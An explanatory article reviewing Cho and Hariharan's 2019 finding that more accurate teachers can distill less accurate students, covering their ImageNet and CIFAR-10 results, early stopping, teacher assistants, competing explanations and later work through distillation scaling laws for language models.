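# Cho and Hariharan (2019): when larger, more accurate teachers distill worse students

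## Knowledge distillation and the original experiments

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, usually larger, network, the teacher. Cho and Hariharan, of Cornell University, presented *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* in 2019 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. In experiments on image classifiers, they found that beyond some point, larger and more accurate teachers produced less accurate students. They attributed this to the student's limited capacity to match a strong teacher, and found that stopping the teacher's training early helped.

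The usual purpose of distillation is compression. Large networks are accurate but slow and expensive to run, so an engineer serving a classifier to many users wants similar accuracy from a smaller network. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed in 2006 that a single small model could learn what an ensemble of models had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and gave it the form that Cho and Hariharan used. In one of their tests, on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's probabilities.

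### How the student learns from the teacher

A classifier computes one score per class for each image and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. The student can therefore learn from the teacher's probabilities which classes resemble each other for each image, which it can't learn from the label "car" alone.

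The difficulty is that a well-trained network is nearly always very sure of itself, so the informative small probabilities sit close to zero and barely affect training. The remedy is to divide every score by a number τ, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for class k. Suppose the teacher's scores for car, truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00. At temperature 4 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at temperature 20 they are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The classes stay in the same order, but the gap between truck and carrot becomes large enough to train on.

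During training the student has two objectives, which Cho and Hariharan combine in one loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{cls} + (1-\alpha) L_{KD}, \qquad L_{KD} = -\tau^2 \sum_k \tilde p^{\,t}_k \log \tilde p^{\,s}_k$$

The first term, $L_{cls}$, is the ordinary classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the true class at temperature 1. The second, $L_{KD}$, is the distillation loss, which compares the softened probabilities of the teacher (superscript t) with those of the student (superscript s). α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms.

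To see what the second term adds, take a student whose scores for car, truck and carrot are 8, 0 and 4. It gets the car right with the same confidence as the teacher, but it has truck and carrot the wrong way round. Its classification loss is about 0.02, exactly what the teacher's own scores would earn, so the true label gives it no reason to change. The distillation loss at temperature 4 is about 2.5 higher than it would be if the student matched the teacher. (Its minimum is not zero, since the teacher's softened probabilities are themselves spread out.)

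The factor τ² keeps the two terms in proportion. Hinton and colleagues show that the gradient of the unscaled distillation loss with respect to each of the student's scores is the difference between the student's and the teacher's softened probabilities, divided by the temperature. At high temperatures that difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ, so the gradient falls as 1/τ², and multiplying by τ² restores it. At these temperatures the student also effectively fits the teacher's raw scores by least squares. The best temperature depends on the student. With 300 or more units in each of the student's two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results on the digits, but a student with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

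### Why a more accurate teacher should help

Cho and Hariharan set out to test the intuition that a more accurate teacher should give the student more useful probabilities. If these probabilities help because they describe the data more fully than the labels do, then a network that confuses fewer classes should help more, since it should better identify which images are ambiguous and which classes they could belong to. Earlier work had mostly tried a few chosen teacher-student pairs and assumed that the results would carry over to others.

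Before 2019, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) had tried to distill a 34-layer network into an 18-layer one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They reported in *Paying More Attention to Attention* that distillation hurt the student's convergence, with settings that had worked on smaller images. Very strong teachers may also be a problem because, according to *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022), a teacher that is too accurate and too confident produces soft targets that look like hard ones. The student might then as well learn from the labels. Raising the temperature should fix this problem, so the explanation can be tested.

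### The design

Cho and Hariharan kept the student fixed and changed the teacher. If more accurate teachers are better teachers, the student's error should fall as the teacher's does. The baseline is the same small student network trained from scratch on the true labels alone.

They used two datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and well over a million training photographs, and is much harder for a small network. They set the temperature to 4 and α to 0.9 on both, except where they varied these values. On CIFAR-10 they trained each student for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated every experiment five times, which gives a mean and a standard deviation. For ImageNet they report a single figure per teacher and no repeats. All the errors below are top-1 errors, the percentage of test images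 for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong.

### Results on ImageNet

The student was ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network with 11.7 million parameters, and the teachers came from the same family. In a residual network, shortcut connections carry a layer's input past that layer, which makes very deep networks trainable. In the table, "ordinary distillation" means the distillation loss was used until the end of the student's training.

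| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher error (%) | Student error, temperature 4 (%) | Student error, temperature 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | – | 30.24 | 30.24 |
| ResNet18 | 11.7M | 30.24 | 30.57 | 30.75 |
| ResNet34 | 21.8M | 26.70 | 30.79 | not reported |
| ResNet50 | 25.6M | 23.85 | 30.95 | 30.98 |
| ResNet152 | 60.2M | 21.69 | not reported | 31.27 |

At temperature 4, students trained with any of the three teachers were less accurate than a student trained without one, and more accurate teachers produced less accurate students. The order was the same at temperature 20, where ResNet152, the most accurate teacher, produced the least accurate student. As Cho and Hariharan concluded, the information lost in overconfident probabilities therefore cannot fully explain why student accuracy fell as the teachers improved.

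The choice of teacher makes only a small difference to the student, though. From the ResNet18 teacher to the ResNet50 teacher, the teacher's own error falls by 6.39 points while the student's rises by 0.38, or 190 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much a different random seed would have changed these numbers, and three teachers would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The temperature-20 runs make chance a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. The ImageNet results are clearer evidence that ordinary distillation failed to help with any teacher, even one the same size as the student, though the harm ranged only from under a third of a point (ResNet18, temperature 4) to about one point. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, later used Cho and Hariharan's ImageNet settings and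 found no harm from a same-size teacher. Their ResNet18 student was exactly as accurate as its ResNet18 teacher.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 evidence is firmer because it comes from repeated runs, and it shows a different pattern. Most of these networks are Wide ResNets, residual networks in which the designer can multiply the number of channels in each layer. In a name such as WRN16-8, 16 is the depth in layers and 8 is the channel multiplier. WRN16-1 has 0.17 million parameters and WRN16-8 has 11 million. The table shows two students, each with teachers that have the same depth as the student but increasing width. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

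| Width of teacher | 16-layer teacher's error (%) | WRN16-1 student's error (%) | 28-layer teacher's error (%) | WRN28-1 student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 8.75 ± 0.13 | – | 7.10 |
| 1 | 8.75 | 8.18 ± 0.25 | 7.10 | 7.10 ± 0.07 |
| 2 | 6.27 | 7.61 ± 0.22 | 5.20 | 6.97 ± 0.13 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 7.68 ± 0.26 | 4.69 | 6.95 ± 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 7.73 ± 0.19 | 4.51 | 7.12 ± 0.20 |
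| 6 | 4.53 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 4.10 | 7.07 ± 0.16 |
| 8 | 4.41 | 8.03 ± 0.14 | 4.06 | 7.23 ± 0.15 |

Every teacher helps WRN16-1. The best, WRN16-2, lowers the student's error by 1.14 points. Beyond WRN16-2, the student gets steadily worse as the teacher gets better, and with WRN16-8 the gain is down to 0.72 points. A user who picked the most accurate teacher available would lose more than a third of the benefit but still do better than with no teacher. The 0.42-point gap between the best and largest teachers is well outside the spread of the runs, but the runs don't establish exactly which teacher is best. Cho and Hariharan name WRN16-3 as optimal in their main text, while the means in their supplement put WRN16-2 ahead by 0.07 points, a difference too small to settle with five runs.

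WRN28-1 gains less from any of these teachers. Its best result, 6.95% with WRN28-3, is only 0.15 points below the baseline. With the largest teacher it gets 7.23%, worse than the 7.10% it gets with no teacher, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the runs, so it is safer to read it as no benefit than as harm. The 0.28-point gap between the results with WRN28-3 and with the largest teacher is better supported. The result with a WRN28-1 teacher is identical to the from-scratch figure to three decimals, and may be that figure entered a second time.

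### Where size is not the main thing

The supplement to the paper contains many more pairs, and they complicate the main finding. When Cho and Hariharan made the teachers deeper instead of wider, from 40 layers up to 250, the WRN16-1 student's error rose from 8.32% with the shallowest of them to 8.79% with the deepest. The rise was uneven, as the error reached 8.81% at 88 layers, fell to 8.48% at 100 and then rose again. The 250-layer teacher has an error of 5.27%, almost the same as the 5.34% of WRN16-3, but its student has an error of 8.79%, compared with 7.68% for the student of WRN16-3. That difference of 1.11 points is over twice the effect of going from the best to the largest teacher in the table above.

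Whether the teacher's design matches the student's also seems to matter. One of the other students was a small DenseNet, a type of network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Its error was 7.27% when trained from scratch and 6.82% when distilled from a teacher of the same design and size, whose own error was 7.17%. All eight of the deep, narrow Wide ResNets were more accurate than that teacher, but distilling from them raised the student's error to between 7.39% and 7.78%. Among the DenseNet teachers, the largest and most accurate again produced the worst student, with an error of 7.51%.

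The clearest case is WRN28-1, the student that gained so little from teachers of its own depth but did better with shallower, wider ones. Its error was 6.77% with a WRN16-11 teacher (20.7 million parameters) and 6.95% with WRN28-3 (3.3 million), so here the larger, more accurate teacher was better. Among the 16-layer teachers, however, the student's error again rose with teacher size, from 6.52% with WRN16-4 (2.7 million parameters) to 6.61% with WRN16-6 and 6.77% with WRN16-11. The decline seems to hold within a family of teachers but is little help in choosing between families, and "larger teachers are worse" is too strong as a general rule.

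A change in the training objective can also remove most of it. Attention transfer, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced, adds a third term to the student's loss. At chosen layers, the method squares the activations and sums them over all channels at each position in the image. The resulting map shows where the network responds most strongly, and the extra term penalises the distance between the student's normalised map and the teacher's. This guides the student's intermediate layers as well as its outputs.

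When Cho and Hariharan combined attention transfer with distillation, WRN28-1 reached an error of 6.54% with the WRN28-2 teacher, 6.44% with WRN28-6 and 6.49% with WRN28-8. The largest teacher was now among the best, though all the differences are within the noise. The smaller WRN16-1 student still did worse with the largest teacher, but the decline was weaker, from 7.50% error with its best teacher to 7.79% with the largest. On ImageNet, the combination gave a ResNet18 student with a ResNet34 teacher an error of 30.94%, still worse than training from scratch. Attention transfer without distillation had improved the same student by 1.1 points in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's experiments.

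### How much weight did the teacher have?

It is unclear how Cho and Hariharan weighted the true labels against the teacher in their experiments, and this affects how to read all of these numbers. With α = 0.9, the formula in the paper puts nine tenths of the weight on the true labels and one tenth on the teacher. They describe 0.9 as a popular choice and cite earlier work for it, including the two papers on which they modelled their experiments. But Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the true labels considerably less weight than the teacher.

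The confusion probably arises because some researchers use α for the weight on the teacher and others use it for the weight on the true labels. In the retail banking paper, α multiplies the distillation term, and the advice, attributed to Hinton and colleagues, is to set it close to 1. Zagoruyko's *attention transfer*, the public code for the 2016 paper, sets alpha to 0.9 for the distillation run and omits it from the run that uses attention transfer alone, which suggests that alpha is the weight on the teacher there too. Keras' *Knowledge Distillation*, a widely available code example, puts alpha on the true labels, as Cho and Hariharan's formula does.

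Cho and Hariharan either gave the teacher a weight of 0.1, as written, or used the customary 0.9 and reversed the weights in the written formula. Nagarajan and colleagues took the first reading. The supplement to their paper lists a distillation weight of 0.1 for the ImageNet settings that they based on Cho and Hariharan, and 1.0 for their other image datasets. Their reading does not establish what the original code did.

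The two readings imply rather different experiments. For the student above that confused trucks with carrots, the extra penalty would be about 0.25 if the teacher's weight were 0.1 and about 2.2 if it were 0.9. If the weight was 0.1, it is surprising that such a mild influence pushed ImageNet students below the baseline. With a weight of 0.9, the students were mostly copying the teacher, so some loss of accuracy on the true labels is easier to understand. The comparison between teachers holds under either reading because the weight was the same for all of them. On CIFAR-10, Cho and Hariharan also varied α and found that their advice to stop the teacher's training early held across the range, but on ImageNet they varied only the temperature.

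## Tests of the capacity explanation and of early stopping

Cho and Hariharan considered two explanations for why a student gets worse as its teacher gets better. The first is that the student matches the larger teacher but gains no accuracy from doing so, because a low distillation loss doesn't necessarily mean a low error. The second is that the student has too little capacity to match the larger teacher. They chose the second after measuring how closely students matched their teachers. On CIFAR-10 they used the disagreement rate, the share of images on which student and teacher predict different classes, and on ImageNet the distillation loss. They write that both were much higher for the largest teacher, but their tables only partly support this.

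### Disagreement on CIFAR-10

| Student | Teacher | Disagreement on training images (%) | Disagreement on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN16-1 | WRN16-3 | 1.70 | 6.32 |
| WRN16-1 | WRN16-4 | 1.69 | 6.52 |
| WRN16-1 | WRN16-6 | 1.94 | 6.91 |
| WRN16-1 | WRN16-8 | 1.69 | 7.01 |
| WRN28-1 | WRN28-3 | 0.23 | 4.05 |
| WRN28-1 | WRN28-4 | 0.25 | 4.53 |
| WRN28-1 | WRN28-6 | 0.23 | 4.54 |
| WRN28-1 | WRN28-8 | 0.31 | 4.81 |

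If WRN16-1 lacked the capacity to match the larger teachers, it should disagree with them more on the training images, where it was trained to match them. Its disagreement on those images is no higher with the largest teacher than with the smallest, and it rises steadily with teacher size only on test images. The student seems to fit all four teachers about equally well, but the fit carries over less well to new images when the teacher is large, so the problem is more one of generalisation than of capacity.

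However, the training figures can't rule out a capacity problem. A large teacher classifies nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so a student that agrees with it on those images is mostly predicting the true label. Two networks can also agree on the top class while the rest of their probabilities differ widely.

The rise in disagreement on test images is also weak evidence, because a wider accuracy gap between teacher and student raises the minimum possible disagreement. The WRN16-3 teacher has an error of 5.34% and its student 7.68%, so the two must disagree on at least 2.34% of images. For WRN16-8 and its student, the minimum is 3.62%. That is an increase of 1.28 points, more than the 0.69-point rise in measured disagreement. Cho and Hariharan report no control for this effect. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, controlled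 for it by distilling a second student in the same way from a different teacher. These second students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

### Stopping distillation early on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Cho and Hariharan noticed that distillation improved the student's validation accuracy early in training and harmed it towards the end. They suspected that a small student could not minimise both its distillation loss and its classification loss, and that lowering the first was making the second worse. They therefore dropped the distillation loss partway through training and finished training the student on the true labels alone. This method is called early-stopped distillation. The losses in the table are averages over the training images.

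| Teacher | Student error, ordinary (%) | Distillation loss, ordinary | Student error, early-stopped (%) | Distillation loss, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.57 | 2.916 | 29.01 | 2.234 |
| ResNet34 | 30.79 | 1.357 | 29.16 | 2.359 |
| ResNet50 | 30.95 | 1.553 | 29.35 | 2.659 |

The change cut the student's error by about 1.6 points with every teacher, and all three students had lower error than a student trained from scratch (30.24%). More accurate teachers still produced slightly less accurate students.

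The losses are harder to interpret. Under ordinary distillation, the smallest teacher has by far the highest loss, contrary to what the text of the paper says. That value may be an error, since the loss for this teacher fell when the student was no longer trained to minimise it, while the other two rose as expected. Under early-stopped distillation, the order is as Cho and Hariharan claim. But the student spent the last part of its training on the true labels alone, so its final distance from the teacher doesn't show that it couldn't get closer.

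Comparing the loss between teachers is also misleading in itself. By the formula in the paper, it has two parts:

$$L_{KD} = \tau^2\left[H(\tilde p^{\,t}) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p^{\,t}\,\|\,\tilde p^{\,s})\right]$$

H is the entropy of the teacher's softened probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and does not depend on the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Suppose a teacher's scores, already divided by the temperature, are 2, 1 and 0. A student that matches the teacher perfectly has a loss of about 0.83 before multiplication by τ². If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the loss for a perfect match is about 0.27. A student of a less confident teacher can therefore have a higher loss even when it matches its teacher better.

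The published values look too small for this formula. At temperature 4, a loss of 1.357 is divided by 16, which leaves only 0.085 for the entropy and the divergence together. The teacher would have to be about 98% sure of one of the 1,000 classes on a typical image, even after softening. Cho and Hariharan may have reported the divergence alone, which would remove the entropy problem, but the loss would still depend on the scale of the teacher's scores. At high temperatures the divergence behaves like a squared difference between scores, so if one teacher's scores are twice as large as another's, a student that is off by the same proportion has four times the loss.

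Comparing two students of the same teacher is safer. With ResNet34 as the teacher, the student that matched it more closely (a loss of 1.357 against 2.359) had the higher error (30.79% against 29.16%). ResNet50 shows the same pattern. As the first explanation predicts, a closer match did not bring higher accuracy. A shortage of capacity may still be why the student could not fit both the teacher and the labels, so the two explanations are not really alternatives.

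### Shortening the teacher's training

The second kind of early stopping shortens the teacher's training. Cho and Hariharan reasoned that a large network after brief training behaves like a smaller one, so a small student may be able to reach the same solution. Each early-stopped teacher was trained on a complete but shorter schedule, including the usual drops in learning rate, rather than on a long schedule halted partway. The table shows the results for the WRN16-1 student on CIFAR-10.

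| Teacher's epochs | WRN16-3 teacher's error (%) | Its student's error (%) | WRN16-8 teacher's error (%) | Its student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.34 | 7.68 ± 0.26 | 4.41 | 8.03 ± 0.14 |
| 80 | 6.29 | 7.52 ± 0.21 | 4.98 | 7.64 ± 0.16 |
| 65 | 6.51 | 7.50 ± 0.20 | 5.27 | 7.48 ± 0.04 |
| 50 | 6.73 | 7.79 ± 0.11 | 5.50 | 7.60 ± 0.09 |
| 35 | 7.42 | 8.09 ± 0.12 | 6.24 | 7.78 ± 0.22 |

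Cutting the WRN16-8 teacher's training to 65 epochs raised its error by 0.86 points and lowered its student's by 0.55. The teacher still has the same number of parameters, so size alone can't explain the mismatch. Accuracy alone can't explain it either, because the 65-epoch WRN16-8 is about as accurate as the fully trained WRN16-3, yet its student has a lower mean error than the WRN16-3's student. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, suggest that an early-stopped teacher gives the student a simplified target that is easier to fit but has less detail near the boundaries between classes.

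Teachers from WRN16-3 to WRN16-8 trained for 65 epochs all gave student errors between 7.48% and 7.61%, so the penalty for a large teacher had disappeared. But the advantage over choosing a smaller teacher is modest, since the fully trained WRN16-2 gave 7.61%, within the noise of the best early-stopped result. The WRN28-1 student gained more. Its best fully trained 28-layer teacher gave 6.95%, and every early-stopped one did better, down to 6.54% with WRN28-3 at 50 epochs. With a smooth cosine learning-rate schedule instead of a stepped one, the benefit of shortening WRN16-8's training shrank to 0.16 points, about the size of the standard deviations.

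Stopping a teacher's training too soon can also hurt the student. WRN16-3 gave a student error of 8.09% when stopped at 35 epochs, against 7.68% when fully trained, although the main text says that all early-stopped teachers beat the best fully trained one. (The figures for WRN16-3 at 35 and 50 epochs are also listed for WRN16-4, identical to three decimals, so one pair is probably a copying error.) Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found a similar limit when they trained a six-layer network for 5, 10, 15 or 100 epochs. It taught a two-layer student better the longer it was trained.

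On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from stopping distillation early, which cut the student's error with a ResNet50 teacher from 30.95% to 29.35%. Also shortening the teacher's training to 35 epochs lowered the error to 29.05%. With a fully trained ResNet18 teacher, which is no larger than the student, the student's error was 29.01%. Shortening the larger teacher's training therefore removed its disadvantage but did not make it better than the smaller teacher.

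With early-stopped distillation at temperature 20, the larger teacher no longer harmed the student. The fully trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 teachers both gave 29.00%, whereas at temperature 4 they had differed by 0.34 points. This suggests that the teacher's overconfidence plays some part, although a higher temperature had not helped ordinary distillation and the result comes from single runs.

The differences between the students also persisted on a new task. After Cho and Hariharan fine-tuned the students for 12 epochs on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the one from ordinary distillation with ResNet50 had an error of 47.92%, compared with 47.38% for the one trained from scratch and 47.02% for the one that combined both kinds of early stopping.

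### Distilling through a middle-sized network

If the difference in capacity is the problem, it should help to distill the large teacher into a medium network, and then the medium network into the student. Cho and Hariharan tried this with WRN16-8, WRN16-3 and WRN16-1. The student's median error over five runs was 8.04%, about the same as the 7.98% from distilling the large network directly. When the teacher was a medium network trained from scratch, the student's error was 7.61%.

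This failure is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the capacity explanation, because the student's immediate teacher was a WRN16-3 in both cases and the difference in size was therefore the same. The medium network that had learned from WRN16-8 was also more accurate, with an error of 4.80% against 5.34%. Its higher accuracy doesn't explain the poor result, because another WRN16-3, which had reached 4.89% error through five rounds of distillation from its own earlier versions, taught as well as one trained from scratch. Whatever makes WRN16-8 a poor teacher seems to have passed to the medium network. However, the difference between the students is only slightly larger than the standard deviations.

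Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the same idea works. They call the medium network a teacher assistant.

| Student, assistant and teacher | Dataset | From scratch: accuracy (%) | Directly from teacher (%) | Through assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks of 2, 4 and 10 layers | CIFAR-10 | 70.16 | 72.57 | 73.51 |
| Plain networks of 2, 4 and 10 layers | CIFAR-100 | 41.09 | 44.57 | 44.92 |
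| ResNet8, 20 and 110 | CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 88.65 | 88.98 |
| ResNet8, 20 and 110 | CIFAR-100 | 61.37 | 61.41 | 61.82 |
| ResNet14, 20 and 50 | ImageNet | 65.20 | 66.60 | 67.36 |

The assistant helped in all five cases, by between 0.33 and 0.94 points. But on CIFAR-100, an eight-layer assistant gave the two-layer student 44.28%, slightly less than direct distillation, although Mirzadeh and colleagues say that assistants of every size helped. They also found that assistants distilled from the large teacher taught better than assistants trained from scratch, the opposite of Cho and Hariharan's result.

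Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Mirzadeh and colleagues' plain students were far weaker, at about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with about 91% for WRN16-1, so they may really have lacked capacity. Mirzadeh and colleagues also searched for the best temperature and loss weight in 120 trials per experiment and reported the highest test accuracy, whereas Cho and Hariharan fixed both settings and repeated each CIFAR-10 run five times. Picking the best of many trials by test accuracy inflates every figure, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether a gain of a third of a point is real. The search may have mattered on ImageNet, where direct distillation from ResNet50 improved Mirzadeh and colleagues' student by 1.4 points but made Cho and Hariharan's student worse.

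### Poor matches without a capacity gap

A student can fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to do so. Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, using only the teacher's probabilities. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights, yet the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training set. When the teacher was an ensemble, making the student larger had very little effect on how well it matched.

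Stanton and colleagues attribute much of the student's failure to match the teacher to optimisation, meaning that a matching solution exists but training does not find it. In a simplified experiment with two identical ResNet-20s, the student agreed with the teacher on about 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and only 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement.

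Poor optimisation probably doesn't fully explain the results for Cho and Hariharan's CIFAR-10 students, which agreed with their teachers on almost every training image. Stanton and colleagues saw the same pattern with ordinary cropping and flipping. Their ResNet-56 students matched the teacher almost perfectly in training, but agreed with a five-network ensemble on only 84.5% of test images. These experiments don't explain why larger teachers should be worse, but they do mean that a poor match alone is not evidence of too little capacity.

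A closer match was not always desirable, either. Between identical networks, students that agreed more with the teacher were less accurate on the test images, while with an ensemble of three as the teacher they were slightly more accurate. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, separate matching from accuracy mathematically. Their model has a true function $t_0$, a teacher $t$ that lacks one of the factors in it, and a student $s$ that learns only from the teacher. The student's error on the true task exceeds its error in matching the teacher by

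$$\Delta = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(t_0-t)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(t_0-t)(t-s)]$$

The first term is the teacher's own error, and the second depends on how the teacher's mistakes relate to the student's remaining mismatch. If the student matches the teacher perfectly, the second term is zero and the student inherits the teacher's error in full. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor raises the student's true error without changing its training or its matching error, so an engineer who monitors only the distillation loss would not notice. They contrast this with failure from limited capacity, where the matching error stays high, and note that the first case calls for a better teacher and the second for a larger student.

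Hara and Hino's model is too simple to settle what happened on CIFAR-10. It gives the student a new input at every step, so it has no gap between training and test performance, which is where the CIFAR-10 students fell short. They also tie the teacher's size to the complexity of the true function, so they don't test what happens when only the teacher grows.

### The quality of the teacher's probabilities

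*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the student's capacity. Suppose 70% of pictures resembling a blurry one show cats and 30% show dogs. The picture's label is either "cat" or "dog", while a teacher with the true probabilities would supply both percentages. Menon and colleagues prove that replacing labels with the true probabilities leaves the student's expected loss unchanged and reduces its variance, so a limited sample gives a more reliable estimate of how good the student is.

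Real teachers only approximate these probabilities. For a bounded loss $\ell$ and N training examples, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared difference between the student's distillation objective $\tilde R$ and its true expected loss R:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x)-p^*(x)\|_2\big)^2$$

Here f is the student, $p^t$ the teacher's probabilities and $p^*$ the true ones. The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on how well the teacher estimates the probabilities of all the classes, and more examples do not reduce it. Neither term includes the teacher's accuracy, which depends only on its top class.

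Menon and colleagues trained residual networks of 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became worse, as measured by log-loss and by calibration error (the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right). The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student.

This could also explain why shortening a teacher's training helps, if the shorter schedule leaves it less overconfident. Cho and Hariharan did not report the log-loss or calibration of their teachers, so their results can't test this directly. One comparison in their supplement is consistent with it. They used the same four fully trained DenseNets to teach WRN16-1 and a small DenseNet, and the teachers ranked in the same order for both students. But the two students are almost the same size, so the capacity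 explanation would also predict this.

The theory has gaps. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose, and although it limits how bad a student can be, it does not imply that a poor teacher must produce a bad student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) adds that the analysis does not explain why minimising such an objective should improve accuracy. The student's size also seems to matter. When Mirzadeh and colleagues kept a ten-layer teacher fixed and made the student smaller, the benefit of distillation first grew and then shrank, even though the teacher's probabilities stayed the same.

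## Later experiments on image classifiers and language models

A stronger teacher can help a student less than a weaker teacher would, or even produce a worse student than training without a teacher. Cho and Hariharan found the first effect with their smallest CIFAR-10 student and the second on ImageNet. Later studies don't always report both comparisons.

### Much longer training on images

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, distilled an image classifier into an ordinary ResNet-50 that needed roughly a tenth of the computation, with little loss of accuracy. The teacher, which had 152 layers of twice the usual width, reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and the student reached 82.31%.

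The student learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, without the true labels, and both networks always received the same crop of each photograph. Beyer and colleagues also blended pairs of photographs in random proportions, so the student had to match the teacher on images that belong to no single class. Above all, they trained for much longer than usual, and their best ResNet-50 reached 82.8% accuracy after 9,600 epochs. On four smaller datasets the student always reached the teacher's accuracy eventually, but after 100 epochs, a common length, it was still much less accurate than a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights.

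Cho and Hariharan trained each student on CIFAR-10 for only 200 epochs, so their ranking of teachers may partly reflect how quickly a student approaches each teacher rather than how close it can get. Slow optimisation seems to be part of the problem, since a more powerful training algorithm reached the same ImageNet accuracy in 1,200 epochs as the usual one did in 4,800.

More epochs alone would probably not have solved the problem for Cho and Hariharan's students. When Beyer and colleagues computed the teacher's probabilities once per image and reused them, the ImageNet student began to overfit after 600 epochs. Cho and Hariharan's ImageNet students did better when distillation stopped early, but they also had to fit the true labels, unlike Beyer and colleagues' student.

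Beyer and colleagues show that a very large teacher does not necessarily harm a student, but they barely test whether a stronger teacher is better than a weaker one. They compared their teacher with a version of the same network fine-tuned on higher-resolution images. The fine-tuned version, which had an accuracy of 83.7%, gave slightly better students. However, the two teachers are the same size, and a medium-sized teacher might have done as well or better. Yaşar (2026), *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, a smaller study of four ResNet pairs on CIFAR-10, hardly tests the question either. Its teachers differ in accuracy by only 0.07 points, and its largest gain from distillation, 0.21 points, is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

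### A scaling law for distilled language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In ordinary pretraining it learns from the token that comes next in a large body of text, while in distillation it learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. The usual measure of success is cross-entropy on new text, where lower is better. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token.

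Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In some runs they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data, and in others they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, at temperature 1, on text that the teacher had not seen. Busbridge and colleagues then fitted this formula to the results:

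$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | the distilled student's cross-entropy |
| $L_T$ | the teacher's cross-entropy |
| $\tilde L_S$ | the cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens |
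| $N_S$ | the student's number of parameters, not counting its token embeddings |
| $D_S$ | the number of tokens in the student's distillation |
| $d_1$ | the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$ at which the formula changes from one regime to the other |
| $f_1$ | how gradual that change is |
| $c_0$, $c_1$ | exponents that set how strongly the teacher's cross-entropy affects the student's shortfall |
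| $A$, $B$, $\alpha'$, $\beta'$, $\gamma'$ | constants that set how much the student gains from more parameters and more tokens |

The first term is the teacher's cross-entropy, and the rest is the student's shortfall from it. All the constants are positive, so a better teacher (a lower $L_T$) lowers the first term but always increases the shortfall. The student improves only as long as the first term falls by more than the shortfall grows.

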